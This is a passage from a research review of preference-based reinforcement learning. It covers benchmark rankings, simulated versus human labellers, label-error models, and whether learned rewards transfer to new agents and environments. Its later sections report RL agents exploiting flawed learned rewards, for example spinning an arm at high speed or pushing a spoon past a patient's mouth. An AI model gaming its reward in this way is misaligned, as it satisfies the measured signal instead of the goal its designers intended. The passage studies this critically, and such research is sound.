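1. The model predicts the change in state and the reward together, with one loss for both. If the state numbers are much larger than the reward, training mostly improves the state predictions. As an invented example with squared errors, suppose a state number changes by 10 and the reward is 0.5. Getting the state wrong by 10% adds 1 to the loss, while predicting no reward at all adds only 0.25. On a task in which the humanoid must stand up, the model predicted rewards near zero even where the real ones were well above it. Since 95% of MBPO's training data comes from the model, the agent learned that nothing it did was worth much.
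2. The model predicts how the state will change instead of what the next state will be. On the same task this made its predictions much more uncertain.

The repair rescales the state and reward targets separately and predicts the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone. Together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven DeepMind tasks where it had previously learned nothing, while keeping its good results on all six Gym tasks. Two later variants of MBPO, which discard or penalise uncertain predictions, inherited the original fault, which Gym had not revealed. They also failed on the standing humanoid until they received the same repair.

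The repair for one suite did not measurably hurt performance in the other, as it probably would have if the two suites simply needed different methods. The reversal came largely from a flaw in the algorithm that showed up in only one suite. This answers the objection better than pointing out how similar the robots look.

The objection still partly holds for the hopper, since the two tasks on which the repair failed were both DeepMind hopper tasks. The DeepMind hopper reports contact forces, which jump abruptly when the foot touches the ground, but MBPO's model assumes smooth, bell-shaped uncertainty. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the contact readings, the repaired method matched SAC at standing but not at hopping, so the original reversal, on the hopping task, is still not fully explained. Calling the hoppers different tasks also doesn't show which difference matters, and a reader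 needs to know that before applying the result to a third robot.

### Rankings in feedback learning

None of these agents learned from human feedback. They used the built-in reward or, with DIAYN, no task reward. The results are still relevant to feedback experiments because a preference method contains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and can be sensitive to the same things, though it may not be sensitive to all of them. The reward models in *B-Pref* limit their scores to between −1 and 1 whatever the environment's own reward looks like, so differences in reward scale between suites would affect the agent less.

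Lee and colleagues' comparison of PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, is the closest thing to a hopper study for preferences. It covers all of the benchmark's tasks and teachers. PEBBLE did better in most environments, with its largest gains in manipulation. This suggests a fairly stable ranking, but with only two methods, any two tasks would rank them the same way half the time by chance. PEBBLE also trains its agent with SAC, while PrefPPO uses PPO, an algorithm that cannot reuse old experience, so PEBBLE's lead may come as much from SAC as from how it handles preferences.

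Lee and colleagues also tuned each method separately for each environment. PEBBLE's learning rate was five times higher on Walker than on Quadruped. Their ranking therefore applies to tuned methods, whereas the hopper study held the settings fixed. Someone who uses human feedback because no true reward exists has nothing comparable to tune against, so fixed settings are probably closer to their situation.

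They then compared rules for choosing which pairs to show the teacher:

| Rule | How it picks pairs | Result on Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | At random | Baseline |
| Disagreement | Where several reward models differ most in their predictions | Better than uniform |
| Entropy | Where one reward model's prediction is closest to even | Better than uniform |
| Coverage | So that the chosen pairs differ as much as possible from one another | No better than uniform, and slower to compute |

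Rules that combined coverage with disagreement or entropy did worse than disagreement or entropy alone. With the teacher that called ties, the disagreement and entropy rules received more ties than the others but still led to higher returns, perhaps because a tie on an uncertain pair is informative.

These results are averages over ten runs, but all on one robot. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of design decisions vary with the task, but their experiment therefore cannot show this for query selection. Other results suggest they are right. Christiano and colleagues found that active selection made performance worse on some tasks, and random selection overtook it in one of Páez Franco's conditions. Shin and colleagues found that the choice of selection rule mattered a lot in a maze but hardly at all on a hopper, so a task can also fail to rank methods because they all score about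 the same.

More recent papers report clearer changes in how methods rank from task to task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested feedback from a simulated teacher in ten environments (six MuJoCo bodies, one manipulation task and three driving tasks). The teacher gave six kinds of feedback: comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, corrections of the agent's behaviour, descriptions (a score for a group of similar states and actions) and preferences between such groups. Each reward model learned from about 10,000 pieces of feedback, and the results are averages over five runs.

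The two descriptive kinds generally did best, but demonstrations won on Swimmer, a simulated swimming body. Metz and colleagues also averaged the reward models from all six kinds. The combination matched the best single kind on Half-Cheetah, but on the two-legged Walker2d it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Both tasks come from the same suite and reward running or walking forward, so an experimenter who wanted "a locomotion task" could easily have picked either one, and the choice would have changed the conclusion about combining feedback. The lead of descriptions also calls for caution, because the program computes each one by averaging the true reward over a group of states, which gives the reward model something close to the true reward itself. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult.

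In the fixed-budget results for RIME, the ranking of two preference methods may change with the task. With 30% of labels reversed, RIME beat PEBBLE on Walker and Button Press but fell behind it on Hammer, though five runs are too few to settle the order there. Even so, the Walker result alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a method for Hammer.

The ranking of methods can also change on the same task when the type of label error changes. RIME first did well with random errors. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested it on three walking and running bodies and three manipulation tasks, with errors that depended on the content of each pair. In most of these settings, methods with no filter for wrong labels did better than RIME.

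One of their error types shows why a filter can fail, because it reverses the labels on the pairs that the current reward model separates least clearly. If the predicted totals of two segments differ by 0.1, a correct label has a loss of 0.64 and a reversed one 0.74, and no threshold can reliably separate the two. The losses are much further apart on a pair with a clear winner. If the filter leaves these errors in place, the reward model learns from them, and later correct labels may be mistaken for errors. That might be why RIME does worse than methods that keep every label, though Li and colleagues mainly stress that errors with a pattern are harder to detect.

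On Walker, RIME did better when the teacher's errors depended on how much torque the two segments used than when the same share of errors fell at random, so errors that depend on content are not always worse for it. A ranking of preference methods therefore applies to a combination of task and teacher, and an experimenter who keeps Walker but changes the teacher is running a different test.

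## Whether simulated labels stand in for people's

Replacing a program with a person is the biggest change an experimenter can make to the teacher. Several studies have done this on tasks with a known reward, so agents trained by programs and agents trained by people can be scored on the same scale.

### The first comparisons

Christiano and colleagues compared feedback from people with feedback from an error-free simulated teacher on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The table gives the results by task.

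| Task | Human labels | Result with people, compared with the simulated teacher | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged body | 700 | Clearly better | The instructions asked for an upright robot, which turned out to help learning |
| The other simulated robots | 700 | Between equally efficient and half as efficient per label | None given |
| Most Atari games | 5,500 | Similar or slightly worse, often like 40% fewer simulated labels | None given |
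| Q*bert | 5,500 | Never got past the first level | Short clips of the game are confusing |
| Enduro, a car race | 5,500 | Better | People gave credit for progress towards overtaking |

In Enduro, a person can be more useful than the true reward. An unskilled agent seldom overtakes another car. If neither of two clips earns any points, the simulated teacher labels them a tie, but a person can see which car is getting closer to the one ahead.

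People therefore did better than the program on some tasks and worse on others, mostly for reasons other than carelessness. The evidence for any single task is weak, because each human result comes from one run. On two of the eight robots, one of the researchers gave the labels.

### Fifty people per pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made a much larger comparison. They trained the two-legged Walker body to stand, walk and run, using the same learning method throughout:

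1. The agent explored for 10,000 steps without any feedback. The first pairs were therefore identical for all three tasks and both kinds of teacher.
2. Every 20,000 steps, the program picked 200 pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Fifty people judged each pair. They could prefer either clip, call a tie or say that they couldn't tell.
3. The most common answer became the label. Pairs on which most people couldn't tell dropped out, at most 27 in any round.
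4. The reward model trained on 100 of the remaining pairs. Ten rounds supplied 1,000 labels per task, the last at step 190,000, and the agent then trained without new labels until step 500,000.

The simulated teacher was the oracle, which always prefers the larger true reward. The table shows normalised returns over ten runs. The figures for the last two periods are averages of the ratio over all steps in each period, so they measure the speed of learning as well as the final skill.

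| Period | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps after the first round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People's labels did better after the first round. The 1.01 for running means only that the agent matched a reference agent with equally little training, not that it could run. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. At that stage the body mostly flails, and the crowd often called a tie where the oracle picks a winner, however small the difference. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a teacher that called ties was more useful than the oracle on Quadruped, and such a teacher might have closed the early gap.

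The two sets of agents then performed about equally until the last round, after which the oracle's agents did better by 0.35 on standing, 0.11 on walking and 0.07 on running. Standing is the easiest of the three for ordinary reinforcement learning, so an experimenter cannot assume that simulated labels are a safe substitute just because a task is simple.

Metcalf and colleagues' explanation is that people have trouble guiding an agent whose behaviour already resembles the goal, so the reward learned from their labels is unreliable for the best behaviour. But their measurements of agreement fit this explanation poorly. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, which they say suggests the choices became easier. On the standing task, where the final gap was largest, people agreed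 strongly on most pairs by the eighth round.

Another possibility is that the crowd shared an idea of good standing that differed from the built-in formula. Something similar may have happened with walking, where the paper's example has both feet off the ground and is really a run. The experiment can't show whether the crowd made mistakes or wanted something else, because the formula that produced the oracle's labels also scored every agent.

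In the first round, the crowd's label differed from the oracle's on 29% of pairs for standing, 25% for walking and 42% for running. Random individual mistakes are unlikely to be the cause, because if each person independently erred 40% of the time, a majority vote of 50 people would be wrong on only about 8% of pairs. Some of the differences were ties, which the oracle never gave, but the rest must come largely from mistakes or preferences that people shared.

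Picking the pairs on which people agreed most did not help much either. After one round, labels with the highest agreement gave 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, below the 0.66 and 0.87 from pairs picked at random, but did slightly better on running. The pairs with the lowest agreement did worst on all three. Discarding contested pairs to clean up the data may also remove useful information.

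Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated labels are good enough for developing methods and testing their parts, but that results from the end of training may not carry over to people. The first conclusion goes beyond what their experiment showed, because they used only one learning method and so could not check whether two methods would rank the same way with people's labels as with the oracle's.

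The small spread between runs may understate how much the result would change with another crowd or another set of pairs. The crowd gave about 280,000 answers, roughly enough for one set of pairs per task and round. Ten runs with their own pairs would have needed about three million, so the runs must have shared a pool of labels.

### Comparing methods under both teachers

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) provides some evidence about whether simulated and human labels rank methods the same way. It introduces DPPO, which trains an agent directly on comparisons of recorded behaviour, and tests it against two agents that used the same kind of learned reward but different training algorithms. DPPO had the best average with both simulated and human labels. The gap between the other two agents depended on the labels, because one scored about the same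 with either kind, while the other, which used conservative Q-learning, did much worse with simulated labels.

A simulated teacher can also favour one type of reward model by the way it is built. The standard teacher and the standard reward model both give every step of a segment equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, argue that people do not judge this way, because one remarkable moment can decide the matter and earlier events affect how they see later ones. Their model predicts

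P(A ≻ B) = exp(Σ w(A, t) r̂(A, t)) / [exp(Σ w(A, t) r̂(A, t)) + exp(Σ w(B, t) r̂(B, t))]

where the score r̂ at step t can depend on everything that has happened in the segment so far, and the weight w on the whole segment. Setting all the weights to 1 and letting each score depend only on the current state and action gives back the usual formula.

With human labels for a four-legged robot in a maze, the new model averaged 49 and the standard model 20, compared with 59 for the true reward. On robot-arm tasks, the two models scored almost the same, at 75 and 73. Labels from a simulated teacher that sums rewards never need the new model's extra flexibility, so experiments with such a teacher can't show whether people's labels need it.

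The most recent comparison is in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Over seven sets of recordings, its method averaged 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the difference came from the two walker datasets, and the largest drop was from 108 to 91 on walker recordings of mixed quality. The human labels for that dataset came from Kim and colleagues, whose own method scored 110 there, though it may have used more of them. How much an agent loses when people replace the program therefore seems to depend on the method as well as the task. (Two of the robot-arm rows have identical simulated scores, which may be a copying error.)

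### Why the form of the error matters

An error rate is an average over all pairs, so it doesn't show where the errors fall. If labels are flipped less than 50% of the time on every pair, collecting more of them will eventually recover the right order. But if labels on some kind of pair are flipped more than 50% of the time, collecting more will only make the reward model more confident in the wrong order there.

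Suppose a teacher compares 1,000 pairs of walking robots and gets 100 wrong. In 100 of the pairs, a fast, lurching gait is up against a slow, steady one, and the built-in reward favours speed. The error rate is 10% in each of these cases:

- If the errors fall at random, about ten of those 100 labels are wrong, and the reward model still learns to prefer speed.
- If all the errors fall on those 100 pairs, the reward model learns to prefer the slow gait, and the agent never learns to walk fast.
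- If all the errors fall on pairs whose true rewards are almost equal, the agent loses hardly anything, because either segment was nearly as good as the other.

Li and colleagues generated several such types of error. They used three tasks from the DeepMind suite (Walker, Half-Cheetah and Quadruped) and three with Meta-World's robot arm (Hammer, Button Press and Sweep Into). For most types, they ranked the pairs by some property and reversed the labels of the highest-ranked pairs until the error rate reached a level between 10% and 40%.

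| Type of error | Labels that the program reverses |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Those on pairs with the smallest distance between the two segments' states and actions. A second version compresses the segments with a neural network first |
| Magnitude | A random selection, with a probability that depends on the difference in torque between the segments, or in the arm's movement |
| Uncertainty | Those on pairs to which the current reward model gives the most similar totals |
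| Hybrid | Those with the highest weighted average of uncertainty and one of the first two properties |
| Adversarial | Those whose reversed version looks most plausible to the current reward model |

The study compared RIME, which filters suspect labels, with three methods that have no such filter, including PEBBLE. The filter lowered returns in several of the Half-Cheetah conditions. Each figure below is an average return over five runs.

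| Errors on Half-Cheetah | RIME, 30% | PEBBLE, 30% | RIME, 40% | PEBBLE, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 473 | 466 | 309 | 234 |
| Similarity | 381 | 399 | 270 | 231 |
| Uncertainty | 182 | 322 | 2 | 188 |
| Similarity and uncertainty | 295 | 514 | 0 | 280 |

PEBBLE did no worse with errors on similar, uncertain pairs than with random errors, as expected from the third case above. RIME, however, stopped learning altogether at an error rate of 40%. The harm therefore came from combining these errors with RIME's filter, and a test with random errors would have missed it.

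Li and colleagues' conclusion that methods without a filter usually do better than RIME needs some care. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the Half-Cheetah conditions, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but it had three competitors, and four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time. Excluding random errors, RIME had a higher average than PEBBLE in 54 of 84 conditions, including 24 of 28 on Quadruped but only 10 of 28 on Half-Cheetah. The filter still seems worth having on some tasks, but its value depends a great deal on the task and the form of the errors.

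On the robot-arm tasks, the effect of wrong labels depended on the type of error as well as the error rate. On Button Press with 40% of the labels wrong, RIME's return was 1,238 with random errors, 2,907 with magnitude errors and 68 with uncertainty errors. On Hammer, the return was 1,378 with 10% similarity errors and 2,391 with 30% random errors, though runs varied by around 1,000. Mistakes about similar segments can therefore be harmful. Two segments can look alike and still differ in value if, for example, a small difference in the gripper's position decides whether it picks up the hammer.

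Some of the comparisons with random errors are less fair than they look. For the hybrid that uses magnitude, Li and colleagues tried several weightings and report the "optimum" one for each task and rate, apparently the most harmful. The magnitude errors have a different problem. Their formula is

N = σ(β log(1 + |Δ|) · sign(Δ))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant and Δ is the first segment's average torque minus the second's. With β = 1 and Δ = 1, N is 0.67. Showing the same two segments in the opposite order makes Δ = −1 and N = 0.33. The chance of error thus depends on which clip comes first, although the paper assumes that order makes no difference. Averaged over both orders, N is always 0.5, so these errors may be closer to random ones than the description suggests.

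No person gave any of these labels. The nearest substitute was a vision-language model comparing still images. In CartPole, the smallest of three such models got 46% of its labels wrong, mostly on images that looked alike, and the agent's return was −201, much better than the −2,237 from random errors at the same rate. But a larger model with 7% errors gave −158, much worse than the −22 from random errors at that rate. The larger models had one run each, so this could be due to chance. Li and colleagues leave the question of how often people make these kinds of errors to future user studies.

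### What people believe about the agent

In all of these simulations, the chance of an error depends on the two segments and sometimes on the state of the reward model. A person's answer can also depend on something that neither segment shows.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. Someone who sees a clip of the car driving safely along the cliff has to guess whether it could do so again. Their model replaces the reward at each step with the advantage A, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

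P(A₁ ≻ A₂) = exp(α Σ γᵗ A(A₁, t)) / [exp(α Σ γᵗ A(A₁, t)) + exp(α Σ γᵗ A(A₂, t))]

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two segments, α sets how consistently the person chooses, and γ discounts later steps. The advantage depends on how the person imagines the agent will act afterwards, so two people with the same goal can choose different segments.

To test whether such beliefs affect real answers, they showed people pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, all of it legal. Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

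People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence, and 113 of the original 259 participants failed the checks. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs can shift preferences, but weak evidence about how much they do so in ordinary labelling.

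A second experiment used simulated labels to measure how a labeller's wrong belief about the agent's random actions affects the agent's return. The agent crossed a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, and took a random action with a fixed probability. The simulated labeller assumed a value for this probability, which could be wrong. When the agent acted at random half the time, its average return was −7.4 if the labeller assumed the correct probability and −8.5 if it assumed zero. When the agent never acted at random, the returns were 7.9 with the correct assumption and 3.5 with an assumed probability of 50%. But when the true probability was 10%, a labeller that assumed zero produced a better agent than one that assumed 10%.

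A simulated teacher that sums true rewards would count a cautious preference for the slower clip as an error whenever the faster clip earned more. But that preference seems reasonable if the agent really is clumsy. Such "errors" could also change during training, as people watch the agent improve.

### Labellers with different error rates

Projects with many labellers have to combine answers from careful and careless people. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 labellers, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. They based that range on an earlier study by Brown and colleagues, who observed rates of 12% to 37% in people.

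Their method estimates each labeller's reliability without knowing any right answers. Careful labellers tend to agree with one another, while a careless one agrees with nobody in particular. Write each answer as +1 or −1. If errors are independent and each answer is right equally often as +1 and −1, the covariance between labellers i and j is

(1 − 2εᵢ)(1 − 2εⱼ)

where ε is each labeller's error rate. The main pattern in the table of covariances (its leading eigenvector) therefore gives each labeller a weight roughly proportional to 1 − 2ε. Someone with 10% errors gets four times the weight of someone with 40%.

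Suppose a crowd consists of one labeller who is wrong 10% of the time and two who are wrong 40% of the time. A majority vote is wrong 21% of the time, so it does worse than the best labeller alone. If the best labeller's vote has a weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.2 each, the best labeller always outvotes the other two, and the error rate is 10%.

Weighted votes had fewer errors than majority votes in about 90% of the simulated crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage grew with the spread of error rates. Weighting also led to higher returns on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah in a crowd chosen because weighting had made its labels more accurate. The returns were closer together in a crowd where weighting had made little difference to the labels.

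The same weights can reveal that some labellers have different goals. In one simulation, 11 labellers wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups while the robot was poorly trained. After more training, the robot did both things well, so the groups no longer disagreed about the clips and the method could not tell them apart. Labellers with different goals can therefore seem to agree because they never have to choose between those goals when comparing a pair of clips.

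The weights depend on labellers making errors independently. The simulation guarantees this, but real people's errors may be correlated. If everyone misjudges depth because the video is flat, they will agree with one another and the method will rate them all as reliable. Metcalf and colleagues' standing task may be an example of such agreement. Chhan and colleagues state that they have not used human labellers but plan to.

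### Claims for each kind of teacher

A simulated teacher can support a conditional claim, for example that a method loses a fifth of its return on Walker when 20% of the labels are wrong at random. Simulated labels are also better than human labels for finding out why a method fails, as the Half-Cheetah results for RIME show.

A result with simulated labels cannot establish how well an agent will do with human ones. Agents trained on the oracle's labels reached 0.96 on the standing task, while those trained on the crowd's labels reached 0.61. In Enduro, however, agents did better with labels from people than with labels from the simulated teacher. Such a result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the result with human labels.

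Claims that one method is better than another fall in between. They are more believable if the methods rank in the same order under several kinds of label error, including some that depend on the content of the pair. Testing only with errors that flip every label with the same probability is a weak basis for preferring a method with a filter, because such filters handle those errors best.

Showing that a method tolerates human error requires human labels. A task with a known reward is still useful, because the experimenter can see on which pairs people's labels depart from the reward and by how much. A few hundred such labels would also be enough to model the next simulated teacher's errors on the ones people make.

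## Whether a good score shows that the right reward was learned

Researchers call a method "robust" in two senses. The first is that the agent keeps its score in the training task even when many labels are wrong, and most of the experiments so far measured this. The second is that the learned reward still produces the right behaviour when someone trains a new agent on it or changes the environment. A method can be robust in the first sense but not the second, because an agent's score depends only on the situations it visits.

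Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a high score to a walking robot that lies on its back and kicks. If the agent tries this during training, the behaviour appears in later comparisons and the teacher's answers lower its score. If the agent never tries it, the mistake stays in the model and does not hurt this agent's performance, but a new agent that starts from different random weights may find it.

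*B-Pref* covers robustness only in the first sense. Lee and colleagues say they did not explore in depth whether learned rewards hold up under new dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) or new starting states. They plotted learned rewards against true ones on Walker and a manipulation task, and found them reasonably well aligned. But each plot comes from an agent trained on the learned reward, so it leaves out the states that this agent avoids.

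Some experiments come closer to testing the reward itself. Páez Franco trained agents on finished reward models, so their scores show whether a new agent can learn from such a model in the same environment. Agents that learn from recordings also use a finished reward, but their algorithms usually keep them close to the recorded behaviour, where the reward model has data. Such an agent can score well even when the learned reward is almost unrelated to the true one, as the kitchen-robot recordings showed.

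### Training a second agent

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether rewards learned from comparisons can be reused:

1. They trained an agent and a reward model together in the usual loop, with a simulated teacher. They call this agent the sampler.
2. They froze the reward model.
3. They trained a new agent, the relearner, from scratch on the frozen scores.
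4. They scored both agents on the true reward.

The Half-Cheetah experiment used 2,000 comparisons per run and varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. It ran the loop ten times for each training length and trained five relearners on each finished reward. Longer training raised the sampler's return but lowered the relearners'. An experimenter who looked only at the sampler's return would therefore have picked the setting that produced the worst reward.

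McKinney and colleagues think the comparisons are the cause. A sampler that trains for longer between rounds of labelling soon runs well, so nearly all of its pairs show good running. The reward model then learns little about the stages between flailing and running, which a new agent must go through first. This explanation is plausible and fits the recorded pairs, but McKinney and colleagues did not test it by changing only the pairs.

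The second environment is a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The samplers had rarely gone outside, so the comparisons did not constrain the network's scores there. If the network happened to give one outside square a very high score, the relearner went to it.

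Averaging five reward networks removed these failures. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers performed about the same as before. Suppose the five networks score a familiar square at 2 and an unvisited one at 4, 1, 0, 0 and −1. An agent trained on the first network alone would head for the unvisited square, but that square's average score is only 0.8. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging five of them cuts the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

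These results show that relearning can fail badly, but they give no general failure rate. The Half-Cheetah results are average learning curves, and the 50 relearners for each training length share only ten reward models. The effect of longer training did not appear in a smaller, 10-by-10 grid, so an experiment that used only that grid would have missed it. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple task the sampler either finds the best behaviour under the learned reward in every round, in which case a new agent does equally well, or explores so little that learning fails altogether.

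*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports better results from a similar test. Its method starts from a flawed hand-written reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction. New agents trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible return in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring, with three seeds each. When training ran much longer than it had while the correction was being learned, results improved in the pandemic task but worsened in glucose monitoring.

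Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as the original agent. That is sensible, but it means the reward may be safe only for agents that do not optimize it much more than the first one did. The hand-written reward probably explains part of the success, since the method failed in a small grid when they replaced that reward with a random network.

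They also tested noisier labels in that grid. A slight increase in noise did no harm, but performance fell when they doubled the teacher's temperature, which lowers the chance of a correct label on a typical clear pair from 90% to 75%. They ran the relearning test only in the other three environments, so the two results cannot show whether noisier labels make a reward harder to reuse.

### Accurate rewards that teach the wrong behaviour

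Researchers can also check a reward model by testing how well it predicts comparisons it was not trained on. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that this check can fail too. In causal confusion, a model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in its data rather than what makes the behaviour good.

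They recorded an expert that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, and used the true reward to label the recordings without error. They paired each of the 324 recordings with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and tested the fitted reward model on pairs from 60 new recordings. Then they trained agents on the learned reward. The table compares these agents with agents trained on the true reward, averaged over three seeds.

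| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Move the tip of a two-part arm to a target | Bring a spoon of food to a patient's mouth | Scratch a spot on a patient's arm |
| New comparisons predicted correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned-reward score of the agent trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
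| Learned-reward score of the agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the failing agents scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones in all three tasks. A mere failure to learn would not explain this, because it would have led to behaviour that scored badly on the learned reward.

In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. The true reward doesn't directly depend on speed, but speed was weakly correlated with good performance in the recordings. If the learned reward adds 0.01 for each unit of speed, then at recorded speeds of up to 5 it adds at most 0.05 per step, which rarely changes which segment scores higher. But an agent that reaches a speed of 500 gets 5 extra points per step, which may outweigh the rest of the reward. Removing the inputs that don't affect the true reward drastically improved the agent's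 performance.

The same remedy did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input there was relevant to the task. Nearly all recordings approached the mouth from the front, so the model could rank them by the signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the agent learned to push the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

What the reward model observes matters as well. In another Feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, but one trained on the learned reward succeeded only 4% of the time, because it brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. With the food visible, the learned reward gave 97% success. (That is far above the 60% in the table, so even in Feeding the size of the fault depends on the set-up.)

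Label errors made the problem worse, which connects the two senses of robustness. Tien and colleagues used four of *B-Pref*'s faulty teachers, with a milder version of the myopic one. The agents' performance dropped sharply while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. In one of these experiments, the stochastic teacher got fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. By the rule for random reversals, that should reduce the labels' value by no more than about an eighth. But the rule describes only how well labels determine the order of the recorded behaviour, not how the model scores behaviour that nobody recorded.

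The skipping teacher also did harm, possibly because it gives no answer when both segments are bad, although Lee and colleagues had found it more useful than the oracle on a walking task. In the usual loop, the agent's later behaviour supplies new pairs. With a fixed set of recordings, nothing replaces the skipped pairs, so the reward model learns less about bad behaviour.

Tien and colleagues also added comparisons of the agent's own behaviour over 50 rounds. The reward model still predicted comparisons well, but the agent still performed poorly. They describe this test as preliminary, but it suggests that the usual practice of adding such comparisons during training does not always correct the learned reward.

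### Changing the environment

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made colour a misleading cue. A robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each training task the larger cube always had the same colour. They then swapped the colours. The table shows how often, averaged over three seeds, a standard reward model trained on one task at a time picked the right segment.

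| Task | Positions as input, original colours | Positions as input, swapped | Images as input, original colours | Images as input, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

Random guessing would get 50%, so the image models for picking up and pulling had mostly learned to prefer the wrong cube. More comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish "prefer the red cube" from "prefer the larger cube", because both rules fit every comparison equally well. But swapping the colours hardly affected the pushing model that took positions as input, so even a deliberately planted cue does not always mislead the model.

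To address this, Hwang and colleagues attach a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", and train the model to explain the preference by that reason. When trained on images and on four tasks together, both versions of the method were at least 96% accurate after the swap. Agents trained offline on such rewards also succeeded more often in the changed environment. A program wrote all the labels and reasons, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when people give vague or mistaken reasons.

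They also trained the reward model on three tasks and tested it on a related one, Pick-Place, that was not used in training. The standard model got only 55% of its comparisons right, while the versions with reasons got 63% and 66%. But the standard model had scored 58% on the most similar training task, so most of its inaccuracy was present before the task changed. Results from a new environment are therefore hard to interpret without scores from the training environment.

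What such a test can show also depends on how much the environment changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of rewards learned from demonstrations in small random environments with 20 states and five actions. When the training environments had equivalent dynamics, all methods, including plain imitation, did about equally well. As the dynamics became more varied, methods that learned in only one environment increasingly stalled. A test can also be uninformative because the new environment is too hard. In one set of experiments in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), none of the methods recovered a reward that made the four-legged Ant move.

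### Tasks chosen because they show the fault

Tien and colleagues state that they picked benchmarks "that exhibit reward misidentification". This is a sound way to disprove the claim that accurate reward models are safe, because one clear counterexample is enough. It is also a good way to study causes, because researchers can't find out what makes misidentification worse in a task where it never occurs.

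Examples chosen because they show a fault cannot establish how common the fault is. Suppose the fault occurs in five of 100 tasks, and a researcher searches until three of them turn up. The paper would look the same if the fault occurred in 95 of the 100. Selecting the worst results can also exaggerate the size of the fault, because with three seeds per task, some of those results will be partly due to bad luck.

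Tien and colleagues' appendix contains a partial exception. On Half-Cheetah, the reward learned from 780 comparisons had the fault, but the reward learned from 52,326 comparisons rated the agent trained on the true reward well above the agent trained on the learned reward. The agent trained on the learned reward still ran badly, apparently because its training had failed. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward to the simplicity of the task, in which nearly everything depends on forward speed, but McKinney and colleagues' relearners failed on nearly the same task. The difference may instead come from the comparisons, since Tien and colleagues' recordings ranged from expert to random behaviour. That would fit McKinney and colleagues' explanation.

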